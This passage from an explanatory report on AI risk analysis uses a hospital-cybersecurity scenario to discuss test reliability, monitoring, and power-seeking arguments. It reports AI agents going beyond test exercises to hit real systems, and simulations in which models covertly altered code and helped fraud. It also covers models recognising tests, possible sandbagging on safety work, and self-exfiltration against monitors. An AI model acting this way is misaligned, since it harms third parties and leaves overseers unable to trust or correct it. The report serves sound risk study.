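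| | Testing can reveal the danger | Only release would reveal the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the model | Release 4, wait 9 | Release 4, wait 0 |
| Nobody can withdraw the model | Release −10, wait 9 | Release −10, wait 0 |

In this example, if testing can find the danger, it is better to test first, whether or not the developer could withdraw the model later. The ability to withdraw the model changes the best decision only when testing can't find the danger. It is then a stronger reason to release the model, because the danger will appear only in use and the developer would learn nothing by waiting.

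The 4 also depends on a perfect withdrawal. Suppose the developer notices the danger with probability d by the end of the first period, and otherwise leaves the model running. The value of the release becomes:

14d − 10

The expected value is positive only if d is above 71%. If the developer always notices the danger but some people still have copies of the model after the developer withdraws it, the release is worthwhile only if the withdrawal stops at least 73% of the harm. The two weaknesses add up, so if the developer notices the danger 85% of the time and can then stop 85% of the harm, the expected value is almost exactly zero. An analysis needs one figure for the chance of detection, which is the issue in OpenAI's alert on 20 September, and another for how much harm a withdrawal can still stop, which is the issue with Moonshot's published weights.

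Even imperfect tests can justify waiting. If they never raise a false alarm and find the danger at least 64% of the time, waiting is better than a release the developer can withdraw. The choice between testing and releasing therefore depends on how reliable the analyst thinks the tests are.

The example adds everyone's gains and losses together, but developers may not. If the developer earns the 10 and hospitals bear the 150 and can't recover it from the developer, an irreversible release is worth 20 to the developer and −30 to the hospitals. An analyst shouldn't assume that a company will choose what is best for society just because it did the calculation correctly.

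### When each step is reversible but the total is not

The two-period example has one release and one danger, but some of the most serious concerns about AI involve many small changes, each of which looks easy to undo.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the "decisive" account, the cause is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system acting against people. On the "accumulative" account, smaller harms weaken society over a long period, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These harms include misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and economic and political instability. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

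This matters because analysts usually judge one system at a time, and could find every step acceptable. Bales's polycrisis model describes a similar danger, in which separate harms make one another worse.

Whether harms accumulate depends partly on how fast people repair them. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage to public institutions each year, and collapse becomes possible at 100. If people repair a fifth of the existing damage every year, the total levels off at 50. If they repair only a twentieth, the total passes 100 in the fourteenth year. The two cases look much the same after the first year, so early calm is weak evidence of which one applies.

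Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies, and nobody has measured the rates of damage and repair. The accumulative hypothesis is therefore a reason to track the health of institutions, but it doesn't justify assigning a probability to collapse. Small failures may also make society stronger, as when managers pay for backups after a minor hospital outage. The hypothesis holds only if the damage outweighs this kind of learning.

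*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), describes how people could lose control without any shock and without any AI system disobeying anyone. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to object, since a strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. The effects can reinforce one another, for example when companies that have automated their work use their wealth to influence the law in favour of more automation.

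One objection to the argument is that people would still own companies and elect governments. Pensioners keep their influence after they stop working, and people could ask AI advisers to look after their interests. Another is that governments have restrained profitable practices before, for instance when they outlawed child labour. Supporters of the argument can reply that both objections rely on institutions they expect to weaken. A vote is less secure if the government needs nothing from voters, and a company with an AI adviser still has to compete with companies that have automated more. But this reply shows only that the usual corrections might fail, not that they would fail before people noticed and acted. The dispute depends largely on that timing.

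Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI is not in itself disempowerment, because people may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. In their view, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. They argue that each stage needs its own evidence, so showing that people delegate a lot does not show that they can't stop.

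An analyst can apply the same test to a single hospital. If an AI system decides which patients doctors see first, the analyst can ask whether a doctor may overrule it, whether staff could do the job without it next week, and whether the ministry could end the contract. If all three answers are yes, the hospital depends on AI but can still stop using it. The ministry could repeat the questions every year, because a 36-month forecast of attacks would not show the answers changing from yes to no.

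### Waiting has lasting costs too

Caution also has drawbacks. In the two-period example, waiting gives up the benefits of a model that is 90% likely to be safe. Those benefits can be impossible to recover, so a delay can do permanent harm just as a bad release can. If a tool that detects cancer earlier arrives two years late, some patients will have died whom it could have saved.

Waymo's suspension illustrates the difficulty. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers. If that held on freeways and every passenger switched to a human driver for the same trip, 18 such crashes would become 100. But the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it may not hold on freeways and could hide a serious danger to construction workers. A regulator may reasonably suspend the rides anyway, but it should count the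 injuries on the replacement trips among the harms of suspension.

Restrictions can also be hard to undo, so waiting does not always keep more options open. A rule that lets only a few companies offer powerful models may leave those companies rich enough to defend it after the original danger has passed, and by then potential rivals may have closed or moved abroad. Delay can also hurt defenders, who need capable models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

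Delay is most useful when somebody will learn something from it. OpenAI, for example, said it would use its September pause to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have people attack the system to look for others. A pause with no tests planned is like the case in which waiting is worth 0. Before recommending a delay, the analyst should say what question it will answer and how long the answer will take.

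An early tender for the ministry's backups also has option value, since it saves time without committing the ministry to buy.

### Recovering without a recall

The ministry can't recall a model that criminals have copied, but it can reduce the damage the model does. Suppose that in the two-period example, better backups cut the damage from a dangerous model from 150 per period to 60. The expected value of a release is then 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4 per period, or 8 in all, even if nobody can withdraw the model. That is twice the value of a release that the developer can withdraw but that hospitals haven't prepared for. The irreversible release breaks even at damage of 100 per period, so it is worthwhile if resilience prevents more than a third of the original damage.

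The analyst must subtract the cost of the backups. How much to spend on them depends on what would happen otherwise. If a government could block the release, it should compare the 8 with 0. The ministry can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model, so it should compare the 8 with the −10 it faces if the release goes ahead and hospitals are unprepared. It would then benefit from the backups as long as they cost less than 18. It makes sense to spend more on resilience when an irreversible release is more likely.

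This supports the case that Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor make for preparing society instead of relying on control over models. Resilience also helps against undiscovered thefts, unknown models, and attacks that involve no AI. However, it benefits only those who are prepared, and hospitals usually pay for it, not the developer. It also takes time, and if a model is released before the backups are ready, hospitals still face the original damage.

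Backups can restore a hospital's clinical systems within hours, but a patient's death during the outage or the publication of private records can't be undone. The ministry needs to prevent those harms, for example by making fewer records accessible from the network and giving intensive care wards equipment that works offline.

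## Deciding how far to trust test results

Nearly every number in the ministry's analysis so far comes from test results, including the time horizons, the lag of open-weight models and the uplift to novices. These numbers all depend on the assumption that tests reveal what a system can do and how it will behave in use. That assumption became harder to defend in 2026, because the newest models often recognise when they are being tested.

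### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do in a given situation. A system can have either without the other. For example, a model might be able to break into a hospital's network but always refuse, while an agent might keep trying to get around its restrictions and keep failing.

Criminals can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, so the ministry's first premise, about guiding novices through a break-in, mainly concerns capability. If a hospital lets an AI agent guard its network, the ministry also needs to know about propensity, because an agent that is good at catching intruders might interfere with systems it is supposed to leave alone.

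One set of runs can measure both a model's capability and whether it stays within the exercise. In a test that AISI reported in August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of the 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. A capability score would record only how often it retrieved the data. The ministry's scenarios all involve deliberate attacks, so it would need a separate scenario for an agent that hits a hospital by accident.

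Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. These experiments prove that the models can behave this way, but they are poor evidence of how often the models do so in ordinary work, because the simulated situations had unusually high stakes.

### What a clean result rules out

No number of clean runs can rule out a behaviour that a single bad run would prove possible. If AISI had stopped after ten runs, it would have had about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong, assuming the runs were independent.

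When a tester sees no cases in n independent runs, the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes 100 test runs without misbehaving, its true rate of misbehavior could still be 3%. After 1,000 such runs, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30 incidents a month for a hospital agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month. These estimates also assume that the test conditions resemble those in the hospital, which extra runs can't establish.

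A model may fail a capability test because it lacks the skill, because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or because it didn't use its full ability. An analyst should therefore treat the score as a lower bound on what the model can do at that task. The score isn't a lower bound on what the model can do to a real hospital, since developers may have tuned the model to the benchmark. Analysts need a separate assumption to draw conclusions about the hospital from the test.

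Searches of past records can also miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic announced three incidents in which its models had got into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

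The larger search found all four incidents again, which is a rough check on how well it works. But a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The search is good evidence that such incidents were rare, but weaker evidence that there were only four.

### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an unusually detailed attempt to derive a risk rating from test results. Its section on misalignment assesses whether a model might, without anyone telling it to, tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 and focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The argument consists of eight claims.

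| Claim | Anthropic's confidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. | Such capabilities are "unlikely" |
| 2. Known misalignment will do little catastrophic harm. | Expected harm is "low" |
| 3. The models have no severe misalignment that affects a broad range of situations and that Anthropic has missed. | Such misalignment is "very unlikely" |
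| 4. Severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, will do little harm. | Expected harm is "low", with less confidence than in Claim 3 |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent or limit catastrophe from the misalignment in Claims 2 and 4. | "Likely", but only "somewhat likely" for use outside Anthropic |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent or limit catastrophe from the misalignment in Claim 3, if it existed. | "Somewhat likely" |
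| 7. Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. | "Sufficient" |
| 8. Misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately poses little risk. | Risk is "low" |

For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies the probability that it exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards would fail to prevent. Claims 2 to 6 describe these factors in words instead of numbers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the factors.

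Claim 5 treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For most reversible threats inside the company, Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try many times, and that staff would catch at least one attempt and deal with the problem. Suppose monitoring catches 30% of attempts. The chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is then 97%. For an irreversible threat, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, one successful attempt may be enough to cause the harm. If the first attempt will succeed unless monitoring catches it, the chance of preventing the harm is only 30%.

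Anthropic nevertheless uses the word "likely" for both. Its case on irreversible threats therefore needs better detection or some way to limit the damage afterwards, and Mowshowitz isn't convinced that it has either. The 97% also holds only if the misses are independent. If monitoring misses one kind of attempt every time, ten attempts of that kind are no easier to catch than one.

A hospital using Claude would fall under the weaker part of Claim 5. Anthropic thinks outside use is less likely to cause a catastrophe than its own use, but it is less confident that its safeguards would help in outside use.

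### The claims that bear the most weight

Claim 1, that the models lack strong covert capabilities, matters most. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims would fail without it. Much of the argument relies on Anthropic having looked for severe misalignment and not found it, which is reassuring only if the models couldn't hide it.

An example with invented figures shows how much it matters whether checks fail independently. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and runs four checks, each of which would miss the problem one time in three. If the checks are independent, all four would miss it one time in 81, so four clean results cut the probability from 10% to about 0.14%. But if there is also a 10% chance that a misaligned model would pass all four checks by deception, the same results cut it only to about 1.2%, almost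 nine times as high. More checks of the same kind would barely reduce it further.

Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the way it trained the new models, and its alignment tests. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are meant to support "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable to the extent that they are independent, but a failure of Claim 1 would weaken several of them at once.

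The argument also depends on Claim 7, but for a different reason. Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and Claim 7 covers everything it left out. Mowshowitz objects that dealing with the eight threats Anthropic had thought of is little evidence about the ones it hadn't. Kaplan and Garrick handled the same difficulty with a row for "everything else".

Claim 8 limits how low the total risk can be. Mowshowitz points out that if deliberately engineered misalignment alone is a "low" risk, the total can't be "very low". Anthropic still thinks its arguments probably support "very low", but says it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

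The company lists four limitations of its case:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in some contexts might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

A sudden change with scale would especially weaken the argument from earlier models, because a good record with smaller models would no longer be much evidence about larger ones. The other three limitations make a test that finds no problems less informative.

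Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from its models during 2026. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) called the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and assumed that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

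Those incidents weren't catastrophes, but they gave reason to doubt how well Anthropic understood its models, so raising the rating was sensible. But the ministry can't put the result into a formula. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium" and doubts that the words have strict definitions, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two ratings are.

### When a model recognises a test

There is already evidence that AI models can recognise tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing anything about it. Researchers found this using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research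 concluded that this made Apollo's tests less informative.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to leave them alone. Test awareness therefore adds uncertainty in both directions, but overestimating a model's safety is the more dangerous error because it can lead a developer to release the model.

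Even a large improvement in test results can be hard to interpret. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Astra may have better judgement, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Some of the improvement is probably real, since OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break security and safety restrictions across its alignment tests, although the model's written reasoning became a less dependable guide for monitors.

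To see how far to widen the range, an analyst can start by excluding every run in which the model suspected a test. Suppose 1,000 runs showed no bad behaviour. If the model suspected a test in 29% of them, 710 remain, and the highest plausible rate of bad behaviour rises only from 0.3% to 0.4%. If it suspected a test in 95% of them, only 50 remain, and the highest plausible rate is about 6%. Even that could be too low, because the most dangerous scenarios may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, which would leave mostly mild ones in the remaining runs.

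### When a model does less than it can

A model could also perform below its ability without saying so. If it did this on one kind of work but not another, its score would depend partly on how the tester described the task.

Suppose a tester gives a model two matched sets of coding tasks. The model completes 10% of the graded items when the tester presents the work as safety research and 16% when the tester presents it as capabilities research.

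Someone who saw only the 10% would underestimate what the model could do by more than a third. The 16% is also a lower bound, because the model may not have done its best on the capabilities work. An analyst couldn't correct other models' scores by multiplying them by 1.6, because another model might have a different gap or none. It is better to ask developers for matched comparisons like this one, in which the same kind of task appears under different descriptions.

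A gap of that size on hacking tests would bring the ministry's dates forward. If the curve METR fits to its results is as steep as GPT-5's, the difference between 10% and 16% corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. At the faster growth rate, the first model able to carry out the 160-hour break-in would then arrive about three and a half months before December 2027. At the slower rate, it would arrive in spring instead of November 2028, which is still too late for the ministry's first premise to hold.

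### What real use and outside testers add

Tests still have some value. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. If this diagnosis is right, the company had already found the kind of behaviour involved, even though it failed to prevent the incidents.

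Real use provides evidence on a scale that tests can't match. It also limits how much a model can gain by behaving well only when it might be in a test, because a model that can't reliably tell tests from real work has to behave well in much of its real work too. But this evidence is available only where somebody checks for problems. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed its first three incidents only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI, so the months without an alarm before then were not evidence of safety.

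Outside testers can try situations that the developer did not think of, as AISI did with Mythos 5. Outside reviewers instead assess the developer's own report. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the reviewers questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk is low. METR also accepted the low rating in its separate review of the section on automated research.

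In a 2025 review of an earlier report, METR agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal. A reviewer can make this useful criticism without access to the model, but finding out whether such reasoning occurs requires new tests. Jackson and colleagues argue that progress in modelling AI risk will depend partly on independent evaluation. The ministry should therefore ask what outside reviewers had access to, as well as whether they agreed with the findings.

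An analysis should also look for evidence that would fail for different reasons. Three benchmarks run by the same developer may all understate a model's abilities if the model holds back in tests. Errors are less likely to coincide across a private test on a hospital-style network, police records of real break-ins and an outside team's attempt to get the best performance out of the model. Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, which may spot a weak argument but is hardly independent evidence about Claude.

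The ministry should use the test figures differently for attackers and for its own hospitals. If the best model completes the test break-in in, say, 20% of attempts, the ministry should forecast a range that starts at 20%, because attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did. But if an agent catches 80% of simulated intruders, the ministry shouldn't assume that it will catch at least 80% in a hospital. The test shows what the agent can do, but the hospital depends on what it does on an ordinary night shift. The ministry should therefore plan for a lower figure until trials on its own networks support the higher one.

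## Calculating how each assumption changes the conclusion

The ministry now has a rough figure for each of its main premises, and can combine them to see which ones its decision depends on. The simplest useful calculation is:

expected serious attacks = actors × yearly chance per actor × exposure window in years

This counts only the attacks that a new AI capability adds to the baseline. Here the capability is carrying out a complete break-in to a hospital network. Suppose 500 actors gain it, and each then has a 0.1% chance per year of carrying out a serious attack. Counting from December 2026, the first capable model appears in month 12, criminals can use an equivalent six months later, and hospitals finish their new defences in month 24. All these figures are illustrative. Hospitals are then exposed from month 18 to month 24, which is half a year:

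500 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.25

If the actors behave independently, an expected 0.25 attacks means about a 22% chance of at least one.

### One premise at a time

The easiest sensitivity analysis changes one input and keeps the others fixed. The third column below uses the formula unchanged, which assumes that finished defences are perfect. The last column uses the ministry's earlier guess that new backups prevent a day-long outage in only 40% of the attacks that would otherwise cause one.

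| Premise changed | Months before defences are ready | Expected attacks, perfect defences | Expected attacks, defences that stop 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Capability appears in month 23 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Diffusion lag is 3 months | 9 | 0.375 | 0.68 |
| Diffusion lag is 15 months | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Defences not ready within 36 months | 18 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Criminals lose access after one month | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

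The zeros result only from the assumption that no attack succeeds once the defences are ready. The low figure in the last row also requires that criminals depend on a hosted model that its developer can withdraw, and that nobody has kept a copy.

The dates matter so much because the exposure window is a small difference between two larger numbers. A 10% error in the number of actors changes the result by 10%, but a 10% error in the date of the defences is 2.4 months, which changes a six-month window by 40%.

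A change in the estimate doesn't always change the decision. Suppose a serious attack costs €40 million on average, and the ministry could pay €5 million to finish its defences in month 18 instead of month 24. With perfect defences, finishing early prevents 0.25 attacks, which is worth €10 million. A three-month lag raises the expected number of attacks by half, but finishing early protects hospitals for the same six months, so it is still worth €10 million. So the length of the lag matters less to this decision than it appears to in the table.

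How well the defences work matters much more. If they stop only 40% of attacks, finishing early prevents 0.1 attacks, which is worth €4 million and no longer covers the cost. The break-even point is 50%. The effectiveness of the defences is therefore a load-bearing assumption, although it doesn't appear in the formula at all. (Backups would also stop some of the attacks in the baseline, so their full value is higher than this calculation shows.)

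### When defenders wait for the danger

The calculation so far assumes that hospitals finish in month 24 regardless of what happens in AI. Now suppose the ministry starts a 12-month programme only when the first capable model appears. With faster growth, that model appears in month 12, so hospitals still finish in month 24 and the expected number of attacks is still 0.25.

With slower growth, the model appears in month 23, criminals can use it in month 29, and hospitals finish in month 35. The hospitals are again exposed for six months because the ministry waits during the eleven extra months that slower growth allows, so the result with perfect defences is 0.25 instead of 0.

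The pace of AI therefore matters relative to the speed of defence. If defences arrive on a fixed date, slower AI growth can remove the exposure window. If defenders start when they see the danger, the window depends only on their adaptation time and the diffusion lag, unless it runs past the end of the period. An analyst who expects slower progress to reduce risk should say what defenders will do with the extra time.

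Most institutions probably fall between these extremes. If the ministry wasted only half of the extra eleven months, hospitals would finish two weeks after criminals got the model, and the expected number of attacks would be about 0.02. But a ministry that waits for the danger may not hear about it immediately. If it learned of the model four months late, hospitals would be exposed for ten months, and the expected number of attacks would rise to 0.42.

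### Changing premises together

Several premises can fail at once. If the defences are perfect and finished on schedule, a capability that appears in month 23 adds no attacks. If the defences are also unfinished at the end of the 36 months, hospitals are exposed from month 29 to month 36, and the expected number of attacks is 0.29. The ministry could therefore take reassurance from slower AI progress only if its own programme were on time.

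Using average inputs can also give the wrong answer. Suppose faster and slower growth are equally likely. The average date for the first capable model is halfway through month 18, which leaves hospitals exposed for only two weeks and gives 0.02 expected attacks. But the ministry faces an even chance of 0.25 or 0 expected attacks, which averages to 0.125, six times as high. The early date adds more risk than the late date removes because the window of exposure can't be shorter than zero. This is one reason to draw values from the whole range of each input, as Murray and colleagues did in their cyber models, and then average the results.

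The inputs may also rise and fall together. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the number of actors and the chance of success, although more people would probably try an attack that was likely to work. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI makes attacks easy, and 900 actors each have a 0.18% yearly chance of a serious attack. In the other, AI helps little, and 100 actors each have a 0.02% chance. The averages are still 500 actors and 0.1%, but the expected number of attacks over six months is 0.41, not the 0.25 you get by multiplying the averages.

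### Steps that share a cause

The same difficulty arises within a single attack. For two steps A and B, the correct rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

An analyst who multiplies P(A) by the overall P(B) is assuming that success at one step says nothing about the other. Suppose 30% of attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker has an 80% chance of getting into a hospital's network and, once inside, an 80% chance of locking the patient records. For an unskilled attacker, both figures are 20%. Averaged over all attackers, the chance is 38% for each step, and multiplying 38% by 38% gives 14%. The true chance that an attack succeeds is:

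0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 22%

The 14% is too low because most of the attackers who get in are skilled, and skilled attackers are also good at the next step.

A Bayesian network represents this kind of dependence as a diagram. Each node is an event or a quantity, and an arrow runs from each cause to what it directly influences. In this example, arrows run from the attacker's skill to both steps. Each node has a table that gives its probability for each combination of its causes. Analysts can also update these probabilities with new evidence. If a hospital finds an intruder in its computer systems, the chance that the intruder is skilled rises from 30% to 63%, and the chance that the intruder can lock the records rises from 38% to 58%.

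The main drawback is the number of links to consider. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be linked. The ministry's formula has five inputs (the number of actors, the yearly chance, the capability date, the lag and the defence date), which make ten pairs, and a model with ten inputs has 45. The tables can grow even faster, since a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows.

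Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling these links can add inputs too uncertain for the modelling to be worthwhile. They also note that a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. The ministry could draw the whole diagram but estimate only the few links that seem strongest, such as the one between how easy an attack is and how many people try it.

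A network can also leave out routes to harm that nobody thought of. Analysts can allow for these with a "leak" term, which gives an event some chance of happening even when none of its listed causes is present. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which is a reasonable first step but makes their estimates too low if attackers can use routes the network leaves out.

### Multiplying guessed probabilities

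The best-known chain of guesses about AI risk comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation (65%).
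2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems will seek power in ways that cause great damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

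The product is about 5%. According to *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, the format lets critics identify the premises they reject instead of arguing about a single unexplained number. But the product is very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities, and few people can tell whether their confidence in such a premise is 40% or 50%. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 2%.

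A long chain of premises can make a risk look too small. People often avoid numbers close to 100%, even when the earlier premises make the next one almost certain. If six steps each deserve 90%, the product is 53%, but someone who cautiously assigns 75% to each will get 18%. Analysts can also add steps that aren't necessary for the harm. Carlsmith reports that some people think the danger requires AI to advance very suddenly. He leaves that premise out because he thinks serious risks can arise without it.

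In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects to how Carlsmith frames the question. Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could also ask what must go right for humanity to become safe. If five independent things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of success is only 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of failure. Lifland worries that Carlsmith's framing biases readers towards low estimates of risk. The alternative framing biases them towards high estimates if humanity could be safe without all five.

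Chains can also make a risk look too large. If an analyst forgets a necessary step that succeeds only one time in five, the result is five times too high. Estimates of very small probabilities can also be far off, because someone who says "1%" to mean "almost never" may be wrong by a factor of 100. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, says researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

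One partial check is to ask the overall question separately. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes how the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, about his premises and about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI. If a forecaster's probabilities for the premises multiply to 5% but their direct answer is 0.5%, and both questions describe the same event, the forecaster should reconsider at least one of the numbers.

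### Using several models

Weather forecasters combine models built on different assumptions into an ensemble, and give more weight to the models that have predicted well. Nobody can yet weight models of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Comparing their results is still useful. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models may disagree about how much damage there would be but agree about which measure would prevent more of it, and that this agreement may matter more for the decision.

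The ministry already has three models to start an ensemble: one with a fixed defence date, one in which defenders wait, and one with imperfect defences. They give different estimates of how much slowing AI progress would help. All three imply that finishing the defences sooner reduces the number of attacks, but not that doing so is always worthwhile. This agreement would be weaker evidence if the models shared a mistake, such as ignoring attacks on the hospitals' suppliers.

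### What the experts were asked

The published expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe from AI in the table below range from 0.3% to 62%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's overall figures, along with forecasts from a group of four leading AI models.

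Other researchers use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the severity of 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy.

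| Who | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 | 0.3% / 2% |
| The four AI models | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 | 0.47% / 6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
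| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophic outcome | September 2030 | 21.5% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |

The first and third rows come from the same panel. Its estimate for 2050 rises from 2% to 62% when the threshold falls from a tenth of humanity to 50 deaths or $100 billion, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

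Amodei's 25% is the hardest to compare. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he gave it when asked for his "p(doom)", a loose term for the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term and answered in his own words, without a date or a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute later described the figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is more specific than the answer Axios quotes.

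News summaries can drop conditions too. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes the Delphi result as a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". But a financial loss of more than $100 billion could also count as catastrophic, even if nobody died. The experts also assumed that nobody would add new protections. When they assumed practical, cost-effective ones, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%.

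The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they were all the same event under different names. Saeri and colleagues, who didn't ask for a combined probability, say that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The choice between mean and median also affects the estimate. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine experts say 0.1% and the tenth says 20%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is about 2.1%. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk with no proven forecasting record, and may be more worried than other experts.

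People can ask a precise question and then report the answer vaguely. *Introducing LEAP* includes a reader's objection to an earlier report on the institute's panel. The institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, then reported the average answer, 23%, as a probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after the criticism.

### Which premises explain the disagreement

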